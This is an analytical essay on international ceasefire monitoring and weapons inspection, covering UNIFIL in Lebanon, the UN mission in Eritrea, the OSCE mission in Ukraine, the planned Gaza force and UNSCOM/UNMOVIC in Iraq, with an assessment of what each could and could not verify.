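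Confidence in these findings depends heavily on the weapon. A tank round points to whichever side has tanks in the area, while many people could have fired a rifle or laid a tripwire. UNIFIL could not establish the origin of at least 22 other impacts inside its own positions, where access was not a problem.

A party's admission can settle questions that physical evidence leaves open. After fire injured five peacekeepers near the village of Qawzah on 6 March, UNIFIL identified fragments of a tank round. The Israeli army then wrote that it had been responding to Hezbollah fire and had misidentified the UN position, an explanation that investigators could hardly have established from the crater.

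On 22 May, almost eight weeks after the shell of 29 March, UNIFIL gave the parties its findings on Qawzah and three of the fatal incidents. Lebanon confirmed that it had opened investigations into the other three fatal incidents. By late June, Israel had not confirmed an investigation into the tank round. The US-led committee that handled ceasefire complaints had suspended its meetings in March.

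### Lebanon's weapons-free zone

Security Council resolution 1701 ended a month of war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006. It called for an area free of all weapons except those of the Lebanese state and UNIFIL. The area lies between the Litani River and the Blue Line, which the United Nations drew in 2000 to confirm Israel's withdrawal. UNIFIL was to help the Lebanese army keep the area clear, but in practice it depended on the army for access.

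Peacekeepers from UNIFIL, the UN force in southern Lebanon, were kept out of many sites. From 2016, posts of Green Without Borders, nominally an environmental group, appeared along the Blue Line. Israel called them military positions. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hezbollah’s assertive posture in south Lebanon places UNIFIL in a difficult position*, the group's men often blocked peacekeepers who came to inspect the posts, saying the land was private. *Three highlights from the UN’s latest report*, by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, summarises a UN report that listed 11 locations with the group's containers and other structures. From helicopters, UNIFIL had also seen firing ranges and armed men, and the Lebanese army was putting off a date for inspecting the sites. The same report counted 23 incidents of threats, obstruction or damage to vehicles.

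The army also objected to some patrol routes, saying they were private roads or strategically important to it. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, treats these objections as collusion with Hezbollah. An army trying to avoid a fight with a stronger militia might have raised the same objections, so they do not establish collusion alone.

UNIFIL could therefore establish that armed men used the zone, and roughly where, but not how much they had stored there. Some evidence of the amount emerged after the ceasefire of November 2024, when a weakened Hezbollah mostly let the army work south of the river. UNIFIL found 113 caches of arms and ammunition and 67 tunnels or underground structures in four months of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2025). The Lebanese army counted 235 underground facilities closed by February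 2026. Hezbollah is unlikely to have dug most of these after the ceasefire, so most had probably been there for years while UNIFIL patrolled above them.

Access to suspect sites improved too. In spring 2025, UNIFIL visited 16 of the 37 locations it wanted to check. In the four months to February 2026, it visited 40 of 42, according to the United Nations' March 2026 report on resolution 1701. UNIFIL's radars detected no southward fire across the Blue Line in that period. In January 2026, the Lebanese army announced that it had extended operational control over the sector, except for the land Israel still held.

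On 2 March Hezbollah fired rockets and drones at Israel. The Israeli foreign minister said the first barrage came from a place Israel had repeatedly reported to the Lebanese army. UNIFIL has not confirmed this. If it is true, a site Israel had named stayed armed during the months when access was best. The visits covered 40 of 42 locations, a high rate, but the locations came from UNIFIL's own list, and weapons were most likely to survive in places the list left out. Four months without a launch also did not show how many launchers remained.

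A completed inspection can leave a dispute unresolved if the monitor stays outside the building. On 13 December 2025 the Israeli army warned that it would strike a building in the village of Yanuh, which it said contained Hezbollah infrastructure. Lebanese soldiers searched the building twice that day while UNIFIL secured the perimeter, and they reported no weapons or ammunition. Israel suspended the strike. Five weeks later Israel announced that it had killed a Hezbollah liaison officer. It said he had learned of the search from the Lebanese army and given his comrades time to move the weapons. UNIFIL could confirm that a search took place, but not what had been in the building that morning.

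After 2 March, most of the obstruction that UNIFIL could count came from Israeli forces, which had advanced well north of the Blue Line. According to the United Nations, UNIFIL asked the Israeli army to clear 5,273 movements between 21 February and 20 June and received answers to 2,925, or 55%. It cancelled or postponed 1,354 movements and completed 3,919, so at least 994 went ahead in a combat zone without a reply. Israeli troops also destroyed security cameras at several UN positions. Non-state fighters, whom UNIFIL in some cases suspected of belonging to Hezbollah, opened fire on patrols, including one that had just found an active rocket launcher.

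UNIFIL's radars kept recording fire, with 52,514 trajectories from south to north and 6,929 from north to south. Many of those from the north ended inside Lebanon, where Israeli troops were. Each trajectory may represent several projectiles. The radars cannot detect air-to-surface missiles, tank rounds, portable anti-tank missiles or light weapons, so the totals understate the violence, by a different amount for each side. The data can still show when a breach occurred. After a truce began on 17 April, the radars detected no fire from the north for four days, and on 21 April Hezbollah resumed its attacks. Israeli strikes and demolitions had continued in the meantime.

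UNIFIL's mandate ends on 31 December 2026. In late November the force confirmed that it would begin to withdraw at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends*. During 2027 the remaining troops may observe the surroundings of their own positions and protect convoys, but Libnanews' *UNIFIL* explains that these powers do not cover general monitoring of the ceasefire. L'Orient Today reported in September that the United States had categorically rejected an extension in the Security Council. On 27 November there was still no plan for a successor, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026).

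The Secretary-General had offered the Council three sizes of replacement in the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026).

| Uniformed personnel | Watching the Blue Line | Checking for weapons up to the Litani |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,525 | Fixed positions cover roughly two thirds, with patrols and temporary posts for the rest | Yes, and beyond the river where required |
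| About 3,370 | Direct observation of some of the line | Yes, with limited work beyond the river |
| About 1,980 | Critical points and patrols only | Some capacity |

None of the three options could watch the whole line continuously without cameras, drones or other technology. The United Nations would pass on only what governments chose to tell it about the arms embargo, whichever size the Council picked.

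### Eritrea's flight ban

Most of the obstruction in the buffer zone between Ethiopia and Eritrea came from one government, which had invited the monitors in, whereas in Lebanon it came from several parties. Ethiopia and Eritrea had fought from 1998 to 2000. Both then agreed to accept a boundary commission's ruling and to let a UN mission monitor a strip 25 kilometres wide on the Eritrean side of the front. In 2002 the commission placed Badme, the village where the war had started, in Eritrea, and Ethiopia refused to carry out the decision.

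In October 2005 Eritrea banned UN helicopters from its airspace, restricted night patrols and kept UN vehicles to the main roads. The helicopters had carried observers and supplies, but their most important use was evacuating the wounded. Posts without that service were too dangerous to keep, so the UN mission gave up 18 of its 40. Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Security Council that the mission could now monitor only about 40% of the zone. In December Eritrea ordered out the mission's American, Canadian, European and Russian staff.

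The mission could still detect some activity, much of it large and close to a road. In October 2006 it reported that Eritrea had moved about 1,500 soldiers and 14 tanks into the zone, which Annan called a major breach of the ceasefire. Eritrea did not deny that its soldiers were there and said they had come to bring in the harvest. The mission had proved a violation despite losing most of its means of monitoring. It is unknown whether it missed smaller movements in the 60% of the zone that it could not watch.

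Eritrea may have banned the helicopters to conceal a plan to send tanks into the zone, or to put pressure on the Council. It was openly angry that the United Nations had not made Ethiopia accept the boundary ruling, and obstructing the mission was one of its few means of pressure. The later incursion makes concealment more plausible but does not establish that it was the motive a year earlier.

In December 2007 Eritrea cut off the mission's fuel supply. When the peacekeepers began to leave for Ethiopia in February 2008, Eritrean forces blocked many of them at the crossing points. The Security Council ended the mission on 31 July 2008, by which time the monitors had no way to verify anything inside the zone.

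### Counting shells in Ukraine

The OSCE's members created its monitoring mission in Ukraine by consensus in March 2014, at Ukraine's request, to establish and report facts. The mission had no soldiers and no power to search. After Ukraine, Russia and representatives of the armed groups signed the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, it also monitored the ceasefire along a line of more than 400 kilometres and the withdrawal of heavy weapons on both sides.

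Its monitors published a report almost every day. They logged explosions and bursts of fire by time, direction and, where possible, weapon. They counted more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 and about 94,000 in 2021. These counts depended on where patrols and cameras were, so they were better for tracking changes over time than for measuring totals. The reports also listed every refusal at a checkpoint. Both sides restricted the monitors, but the large majority of refusals, around nine in ten in some periods, were in areas the armed groups held.

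Mines further limited what the mission could observe. In April 2017 an explosion destroyed a patrol vehicle in the Luhansk region and killed a paramedic, Joseph Stone. The mission then kept its patrols to asphalt and concrete, so only drones could reach many field tracks and tree lines.

In 2015 the sides supplied only partial inventories of their guns and where they had gone, so the monitors had no full baseline for checking the weapons withdrawal. They could photograph a howitzer on the wrong side of the line or report that guns were missing from a storage site, but they could not report how many other guns had never been in one.

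The widest gap in monitoring was on the border with Russia. Ukraine had lost control of about 400 kilometres of it, and a separate OSCE team watched just two crossing points from the Russian side, until Russia ended that arrangement in 2021. The monitoring mission partly made up for this with long-range drones. In August 2018, one filmed trucks entering and leaving Ukraine at night on a dirt track with no border post. In October, another disappeared shortly after observing a convoy near the same border. France and Germany blamed Russia and the armed groups.

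The mission was most cautious about attribution. On 24 January 2015 rockets killed about 30 people in the port city of Mariupol. Monitors examined the craters the same day and concluded from their shape that the rockets had come from the north-east and the east. Given the types of rocket, they placed the launch sites near two villages that the armed groups controlled. The mission did not state who had fired, but most governments inferred that the armed groups had.

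The mission's routine reports usually gave a direction without naming a side. This helped the mission keep the consensus its mandate depended on, and the monitors often could not say more, because a shell they heard five kilometres away could have been outgoing or incoming. Not naming a side also let each party interpret the same numbers in its own favour.

In February 2022 the mission recorded a steep rise in shelling. The Russian army that invaded on 24 February had mostly assembled inside Russia and Belarus, where the monitors had no mandate, so they could report fully on the line they were watching and still miss the most important preparations. The mission then closed because extending its mandate required consensus and Russia refused.

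### What the Gaza force can verify

The force for Gaza cannot yet verify disarmament because it has not deployed. The Security Council authorised it in resolution 2803 of November 2025 to oversee demilitarisation, secure border areas, protect aid and train a Palestinian police force. On 3 December 2026 its American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said that up to 500 personnel would enter Gaza within 60 days (Cornwell, 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*).

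The peacekeepers will go to Rafah, a largely destroyed city that the Israeli army controls. Daily Sabah's *Trump-backed peacekeeping force to deploy up to 500 personnel in Gaza* reports that Jeffers expected the first contingent to carry out purely military tasks and have little contact with the population. Israel holds about two thirds of Gaza. Most Palestinians live in the remaining third, and any weapons Hamas still has are probably there. A search of Rafah could confirm that the tunnels there are closed, but it would reveal very little about the rest of Gaza. Jeffers says Israeli forces have helped seal almost all the tunnels in his first sector.

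Israel and Hamas have also consented to different things. Israel signed an agreement on the legal status of the troops, according to Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*, and approved a pilot whose only task, in its view, is to disarm Hamas. Hamas has accepted a roadmap from the Board of Peace, the US-backed body that oversees the force. Under that plan, Hamas would hand its weapons to a Palestinian committee, according to DeCamp's (2026) *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*. A mechanism would verify each stage before the next began, and Israeli troops would withdraw as Hamas disarmed. Israel has not accepted this verification procedure. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the roadmap in August and insisted on complete disarmament first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must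 not distract from ceasefire*.

JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* reports that Jeffers answered "First things first" when asked when Hamas would begin to hand over weapons. Once the handover begins, someone will need an estimate of what Hamas holds. An Israeli military official says about 23,000 Palestinian fighters have been killed, and Western officials say Hamas has since recruited thousands more. Because the number of fighters is so uncertain, surrendered rifles could be most of the arsenal or a small part of it. The force will also have to persuade Palestinians that it is impartial while it coordinates closely with the Israeli army.

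### Peace can last without accurate monitoring

The best-known evidence that peacekeeping works is about how long peace lasts, rather than how accurate monitoring is. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the American political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared ceasefires with and without peacekeepers in civil wars after the Cold War. A simple comparison would mislead, because the United Nations does not choose its missions at random. If it mostly sent peacekeepers to easy cases, they would get credit for peace that would have lasted anyway.

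Fortna therefore first examined where peacekeepers go and found that they tend to go where peace is harder to keep. She then used duration models, which estimate the risk that war returns at each point after a ceasefire, and controlled for conditions such as how the war ended, how deadly it was and how poor the country was. On her cautious estimates, peacekeeping cut the risk of another war by 55 to 60%, and on less cautious ones by 75 to 85%. If 10 ceasefires in 100 would otherwise collapse in a given year, about four would collapse with peacekeepers present, on the cautious estimates.

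Fortna also interviewed former fighters and officials in Mozambique and Sierra Leone, which had peacekeepers, and in Bangladesh, where a peace agreement in the Chittagong Hill Tracts had none. Peacekeepers could change what the parties gained from peace, reduce their fear of surprise attack, and stop accidents from escalating. Monitoring contributes to some of these effects, but her estimates are for a whole mission, including its troops, money and mediators. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), an earlier study of wars between states, she found that peace lasted longer under agreements with demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle disputes.

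Her controls cannot fully rule out selection effects. Governments may send peacekeepers where diplomats already sense that the parties are tired of fighting, and no dataset records that well. Still, she found an effect with several different methods, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

Whether war resumes is a poor guide to whether monitors saw what was happening, because peacekeepers may prevent a war while failing to verify the terms of the ceasefire, and a war may begin even when monitors report accurately. Lebanon and Israel had no new war between 2006 and October 2023, so the case would have counted as durable peace, but during that time Hezbollah built up an arsenal in a zone that was supposed to contain none. Ethiopia and Eritrea also avoided a return to full-scale war after their monitors left, despite serious clashes, and they declared peace in 2018.

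### False assurance and the record of obstruction

Israel has long argued that UNIFIL did harm as well as failing at its task, and its officials point to the military infrastructure that Hezbollah built near the border. In November 2026 the Israeli army said it had found weapons and other infrastructure between 100 and 250 metres from UN positions, according to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*. Israel's ambassador to the United Nations accused Hezbollah of exploiting the force's presence to set up positions. If the discoveries are as the army describes them, they are strong evidence of poor detection, because a post that misses a weapons store 100 metres away is unlikely to find one in a distant village.

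They are weaker evidence of false assurance. A monitor can mislead only those who believe it, and Israel plainly did not. It had protested against the posts on the Blue Line for years, and in January 2026 its foreign ministry called the Lebanese army's work encouraging but far from sufficient. The risk was greater for governments further away, which could treat the mission's existence as a reason to do nothing. On 9 February, three weeks before the rockets were fired, the head of US Central Command congratulated the Lebanese army on finding a large tunnel. The find was real, but reports of successful searches can accumulate even if most of the weapons are still hidden.

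Defenders of obstructed missions argue that a refusal of access is itself a finding. In Lebanon, for example, the United Nations treats interference with its patrols as a violation of resolution 1701. A dated list of refusals also shows which places monitors could not observe. In Ukraine, readers of the daily reports could see that monitors had little access to the border, and the mission knew where a drone flight would be most useful. Without monitors on the ground, outsiders would have had to rely mainly on the parties' own claims.

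This reply is right within limits, provided the mission reports what it cannot observe as prominently as what it counts. Annan said his monitors could see only about 40% of the buffer zone, so readers know that a lack of reports from the rest is weak evidence of compliance. UNIFIL also disclosed what its radars cannot detect, but only in a footnote below a total that newspapers are more likely to quote.

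However, documenting obstruction well seldom restores access. In November 2005 the Security Council demanded that Eritrea lift its flight ban and hinted at sanctions. Two weeks later Eritrea expelled the mission's Western and Russian staff, and it kept the ban. The Council did not impose sanctions over the ban. It lowered the mission's troop limit from 4,200 to 2,300 in May 2006, and to 1,700 in January 2007, three months after the tanks had entered the zone.

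## Did imposed weapons inspections in Iraq work?

The weapons inspections imposed on Iraq in 1991, and the pressure behind them, apparently disarmed the country, but the inspectors were never able to certify that. The Security Council gave them the right to enter any site without notice, and Iraq, which had just lost the war over Kuwait, accepted the terms. The monitors in Lebanon, Eritrea and Ukraine had no power to search, and a soldier at a roadblock could usually turn them back. In 2003, after an American-led invasion of Iraq, a much larger team searched the occupied country and found no stocks of banned weapons.

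### How the Council set the scope

Iraq's National Assembly accepted resolution 687 on 6 April 1991, three days after its adoption, according to a letter from the president of the UN Security Council. The Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and made the head of the IAEA responsible for the nuclear programme. He set up an Action Team outside the agency's ordinary safeguards department, whose inspectors had missed the programme before the war.

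Only UNSCOM could name undeclared sites for inspection, even nuclear ones. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, explained why in an essay for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The Security Council had affirmed Iraq's sovereignty in the same resolution, and it wanted a body under its own supervision to make the most intrusive decisions.

Marauhn explains that the rules for disposal depended on the weapon. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological items to UNSCOM, but it could destroy its missiles itself while inspectors watched. The IAEA took custody of any material Iraq could have used in a nuclear weapon.

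The Council had not listed the inspectors' rights in the resolution, so UN officials drafted them and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May. According to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), Iraq first rejected the draft as an infringement of its sovereignty, but signed on 14 May after heavy Council pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. The first nuclear inspection began the next day. Inspectors could now visit declared and undeclared sites without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also copy or keep documents, question staff, take samples, fly over the country and install monitoring equipment.

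In October 1991 the UN Security Council approved a plan for long-term monitoring of Iraqi factories that could serve both civilian and military purposes. One speaker in the debate attacked the plan as "a new type of occupation", run by remote control. The closest precedent was the Allied control commission sent to Germany after the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Germany evaded that commission for years, partly by developing banned weapons in the Soviet Union, and the Allies withdrew it in 1927.

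UNSCOM and the Action Team were small for their task. Stephen Black, a former UNSCOM staff member, gives the figures in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors and policy analysts. UNSCOM had about 50 staff at headquarters, another 50 in the region and roughly $30 million a year, while the Action Team had about a dozen staff. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment, and sent more than 250 teams to Iraq between 1991 and 1998.

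### How the inspectors worked

Before a no-notice visit, a team studied a site map drawn from aerial photographs, then travelled by a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the target. On arrival the inspectors told the workers to stay, while helicopters watched the perimeter in case anyone carried equipment out of the back. The inspectors found a great deal on early visits but repeatedly found nothing after 1992. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, partly blames Iraqi agents, who had bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices and tapped their telephones. Iraq also insisted on 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights so that it could stand down its air defences. UNSCOM would announce a large block of airspace to disguise its destination, but anyone hiding equipment inside that block still had 15 hours to move it.

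The Action Team also visited sites with no known link to the nuclear programme, because they had the machinery to support one. It had visited more than 60 such sites by December 1998. Without a tip from an intelligence agency, inspectors have few other ways to test whether a declaration is complete.

Aerial photographs helped inspectors choose their targets. From September 1991 the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for UNSCOM, which chose the locations and kept the film. One type of camera took detailed pictures of known sites, and another swept wide areas for new buildings, roads and power lines. UNSCOM's chief inspectors received briefings on American satellite images, but UNSCOM could not keep the images because their resolution was secret.

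Satellites were most useful when a team was already on the ground. In June 1991 nuclear inspectors saw trucks carrying huge electromagnets, which Iraq had used to enrich uranium by a method from the 1940s. Soldiers kept the inspectors out of a barracks until the trucks had gone. American satellites followed the convoy to a military compound in Fallujah, and the inspectors arrived just as it was driving out. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team managed to photograph the convoy.

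Interviews were useful mainly for finding contradictions. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme and the work had been defensive. UNSCOM noticed that this account included senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and it eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Interviewers returned to the same people over several years and confronted them with evidence from elsewhere. But Iraqi escorts filmed the interviews, which gave factory workers a good reason to say little.

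Iraq had less control over records held abroad. Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that UNSCOM discovered secret Iraqi deals with more than 500 companies in over 40 countries between 1993 and 1998. Governments usually helped on condition that UNSCOM kept the companies' names from all other governments, including allies. With the suppliers' figures, inspectors could draw up a material balance, which compares what a country has acquired with what it can show it used, lost or still has.

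Inspectors used cameras and sensors to stop Iraq from rebuilding what it had lost. They put numbered tags on important equipment and installed video cameras in dozens of factories, with screens at a monitoring centre in Baghdad. They also sampled the air for chemicals and measured radiation from vehicles and aircraft. The Council asked for a mechanism to track future sales of relevant goods to Iraq, so that inspectors would learn of a new fermenter, for example, before Iraq used it. Ekéus admitted that a chemical plant could still make a small batch of nerve agent within a month or two and then return to permitted work. The cameras also did not cover workshops that Iraq had not declared.

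### Seventeen missing tons

The biological programme shows how much inspectors can learn by comparing a country's imports with what they can account for. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture, called growth medium, to multiply. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a biological weapons plant needs it in bulk. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988. UNSCOM could account for 22 tons, which left 17 missing.

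Iraqi officials said the missing medium had gone to four regional health clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war. UNSCOM could test whether this story was plausible, even though it could not inspect the clinics' contents.

- Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994. At that rate, 17 tons would have lasted them at least 85 years. Even if none of the 22 tons had gone to hospitals, eight years of hospital use would explain less than 1.6 tons of the gap.
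- Most of the medium was of types that hospitals seldom use for diagnosis, but it was suitable for growing anthrax.
- Growth medium spoils quickly after someone opens the package, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of up to one kilogram. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

UNSCOM also had doubts about Al Hakam, a factory in the desert that Iraq said made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. Its drying equipment could produce particles fine enough to hang in the air instead of settling on crops. Such particles would be useless for a pesticide but suitable for a weapon that people inhale.

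UNSCOM reported all this to the Council in April 1995. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, though it still denied having loaded them into weapons. UNSCOM forced this admission without finding any biological bombs. The method worked because Iraq could not change the suppliers' records or invent a believable civilian use for so much growth medium.

The gap of 17 tons of growth medium proved that Iraq's account was false and was strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale production. But inspectors could not tell from it how much agent Iraq had made or whether any was left. In 2002 the former inspector Terence Taylor still listed the 17 tons among the items Iraq had failed to explain.

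### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government assumed that he would tell the inspectors everything and, to pre-empt him, led UNSCOM to crates in a chicken house on a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel. The crates contained about 40 tons of papers, videotapes, photographs, computer disks, drawings and banned components.

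Kamel seems to have told the inspectors fairly little that they hadn't already worked out. His departure mattered because of what his former colleagues handed over afterward. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. In June 1996 UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam.

Much later, a handwritten letter came to light that the head of Iraq's monitoring directorate had sent to Saddam's son Qusay just after the defection. It listed the hidden projects that Kamel might reveal. According to *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg, 2004), UNSCOM found and destroyed every item on the list between 1995 and 1998. The writer also reminded Qusay that Kamel knew Iraq had destroyed its entire stock of biological weapons in the summer of 1991. Experienced American and European investigators believed the letter was authentic. If it is, it's better evidence of completeness than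 anything UNSCOM had at the time, because the writer had no reason to mislead Qusay about what remained.

### Obstruction, spying and the withdrawal of 1998

Iraq was often helpful at declared sites and hostile at undeclared ones. In September 1991 nuclear inspectors refused to give back documents about weapon design, so Iraqi soldiers held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. In July 1992 officials kept a team out of the Agriculture Ministry for 17 days and gave way only when the Security Council threatened force. In March 1996 another team waited 18 hours outside the Irrigation Ministry. When the inspectors got in, they found a burning incinerator, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman conceded that any incriminating papers had probably gone.

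That June Iraq closed five military bases to inspectors on grounds of national security. In *Resolution 1060*, the UN Security Council called the exclusion a clear violation and demanded immediate, unrestricted access. Ekéus then negotiated an arrangement for entering sensitive sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the UN Secretary-General agreed special procedures for eight presidential sites in 1998, and the Council endorsed them and threatened the "severest consequences" for any further violation. Taylor thought the two arrangements had seriously degraded inspections, because inspectors had to wait for diplomats and additional experts to assemble. The inspectors' 1991 powers thus became negotiable in practice, although the law hadn't changed.

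UNSCOM could not find hidden sites without intelligence. More than 30 governments supplied some, but fewer than five did so regularly. From 1996 UNSCOM also listened to communications inside Iraq, hoping to catch officials moving equipment before an inspection. It was reasonable to suspect them of this, but the security services that hid the equipment also helped to protect Saddam, so anyone listening for concealment was likely to hear about his security too. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation for its own spying.

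Ekéus acknowledges "clumsy efforts" by supporting governments to exploit the system, and says they harmed UNSCOM and yielded nothing of value. He had an interest in minimising the affair. Joseph Cirincione, another contributor to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection, considers it far more damaging, and believes UNSCOM eventually lost the Council's support because of the reported espionage and its special relationship with Washington. Iraq had complained about spies since the beginning, often to protect things it was hiding, and now it had a real case.

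The Council was already divided. Under a programme that began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods and choose its own trading partners, and it used that choice to win favour with governments on the Council. Russia, France and China increasingly pressed for relief from sanctions. Meanwhile the United States had made clear that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam was in power, whatever Iraq did about its weapons. Garry Dillon, who led the Action Team from 1997, believed that this policy destroyed Iraq's motive to cooperate. It is hard to see why a government would keep admitting past violations if it expected no reward.

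Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and they did not return for almost four years.

### A second inspectorate and a later check

The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, France and China abstained. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its experts from governments. UNMOVIC, headed by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, hired and paid its own inspectors, which made it harder for a government to give them private instructions.

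Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. By then UNMOVIC could field about 120 inspectors. Rosenberg reports that they and the IAEA carried out roughly 1,000 inspections before leaving in March 2003. They found no convincing evidence of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that flew farther than allowed and began to destroy them. Much of the other equipment they saw was too run-down even for legal work, and Iraq's list of sites for the period since 1998 proved accurate.

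The inspectors also went to places that Western intelligence agencies had named. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Council images of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, they were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close. Much of the case against Iraq rested on claims about particular places, so finding nothing there should have lowered confidence in the agencies that had named them, even though no number of clean inspections could clear the whole country. Vice President Dick Cheney had dismissed inspections beforehand as "at best useless", so their results were unlikely to change his mind.

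The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched after the invasion, had about 1,400 specialists and access to captured officials and documents. It published its main report in 2004.

| Inspectors | What they reported | What the Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Action Team, 1997–98 | No sign of a nuclear weapon or of a practical capacity to make material for one | Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 |
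| UNSCOM, 1998 | Iraq's accounts of its missiles and of its chemical and biological weapons were incomplete and inaccurate | Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological stocks soon after the 1991 war |
| UNMOVIC, 2003 | No convincing evidence of banned weapons apart from the missiles, with old questions still open | No stockpiles, but continued work on longer-range missiles |

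The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam had hoped to revive some programmes once sanctions ended.

Ekéus gives UNSCOM too much credit when he says the Survey Group found that by 1997 the inspectors had identified and destroyed everything the Council had banned. Iraq had secretly destroyed a large part of the missing stock itself, before UNSCOM knew it existed. In 1998 UNSCOM itself concluded that it couldn't vouch for Iraq's declarations. Sellström, a former chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had fully complied.

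The nuclear inspectors could be more confident because a nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials. They had supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor and removed all the weapons-grade uranium from the country. Even so, Dillon accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when searching a whole country for things that are easy to hide. For the chemical and biological teams, much smaller remnants mattered, and no search could realistically rule them out. Sellström points out that a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or dried anthrax would have threatened Iraq's neighbours.

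He also says Western intelligence agencies lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to topple Saddam. The agencies kept supplying UNSCOM with new stories of Iraqi violations. If he is right, they created some of the doubt that UNSCOM could not dispel.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq's position looks absurd in hindsight. It accepted years of sanctions and finally an invasion without managing to show that it had no banned stockpile. Many people concluded that Saddam was bluffing to make Iran believe he was still dangerously armed.

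Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2020 article *Cheater's Dilemma*, based largely on Iraqi sources, offers a different explanation. A state that has cheated and then stopped must decide how much of its past to reveal. If it confesses, it proves that it lied and may receive more punishment instead of relief, but if it keeps quiet, the gaps in its story remain and outsiders assume the worst.

Iraq had made its choice harder in the summer of 1991, when it destroyed weapons without inspectors present and kept few usable records, in order to conceal that the weapons had ever existed. To get credit later for destroying them, it first had to admit that it had owned them, and each admission gave inspectors another reason to ask what else it was hiding. Iraq's first declaration ran to three pages and the final version to more than 10,000, but this did not make inspectors trust Iraq much more. Tucker noticed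 that the declarations increasingly matched what Western intelligence already knew, as if Iraq were admitting only what it could no longer deny.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam's government struggled to carry out its own decisions. Officials who had spent years hiding documents under threat of severe punishment did not become candid when ordered to. Some feared the order was a test of loyalty, and senior leaders did not always know what their subordinates had kept. An inspector who met an evasive plant manager could not tell whether the manager was following a policy of concealment or was simply afraid.

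Her account fits the long series of grudging disclosures better than a deliberate bluff does. A government that wanted to look armed did not need to produce 10,000 pages arguing that it had disarmed. But the two explanations can overlap, since Saddam may have been content to leave Iran guessing while he tried to satisfy the Council. He also had ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of his palaces, and a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection for such reasons.

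Either way, the burden of proof became almost impossible to meet. In 2002 Taylor counted 4,000 tons of chemical ingredients without a satisfactory explanation and thousands of missing munitions. Blix warned that failing to account for an item does not prove that it exists. Inspectors could reasonably refuse to dismiss such gaps, but governments treated them as an inventory of hidden weapons. The same type of calculation had exposed a real programme in 1995, but now it supported the false belief that Iraq still had one.

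### Law, pressure and Iraqi help

The inspectors' legal powers were most useful where Iraq could not physically interfere. Foreign suppliers could disclose their records and a U-2 could photograph a factory without Iraq's cooperation. The mandate also gave inspectors the right to pursue undeclared sites, which they had lacked in practice under ordinary nuclear safeguards. Legal powers were less useful for getting into sites. Iraq refused inspectors entry to the Agriculture Ministry even though it had already accepted a duty to open every site.

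Threats of force often got inspectors access, as in May 1991, July 1992 and 2002. Actually using force had a much weaker record. After the bombing of December 1998, Iraq went its longest period without inspectors. Taylor thought that Iraq cooperated while it saw a united Council and a real possibility of destabilising force, and stopped when both faded. Since they faded at about the same time, it is difficult to say which mattered more.

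The years from 1998 to 2002, when Iraq had no inspectors on its territory, provide a rough test of sanctions. Iraq apparently still did not rebuild its programmes to any significant extent. David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, said that Iraqi scientists and officials had repeatedly mentioned the effect of sanctions in about 300 interviews. Rosenberg reports that corruption and internal strife also held the programmes back. Inspectors had already removed much of the equipment that Iraq would have needed, so sanctions alone do not explain why it failed to rebuild. Sanctions were also a harmful way to gain assurance, because ordinary Iraqis suffered badly while the government held out.

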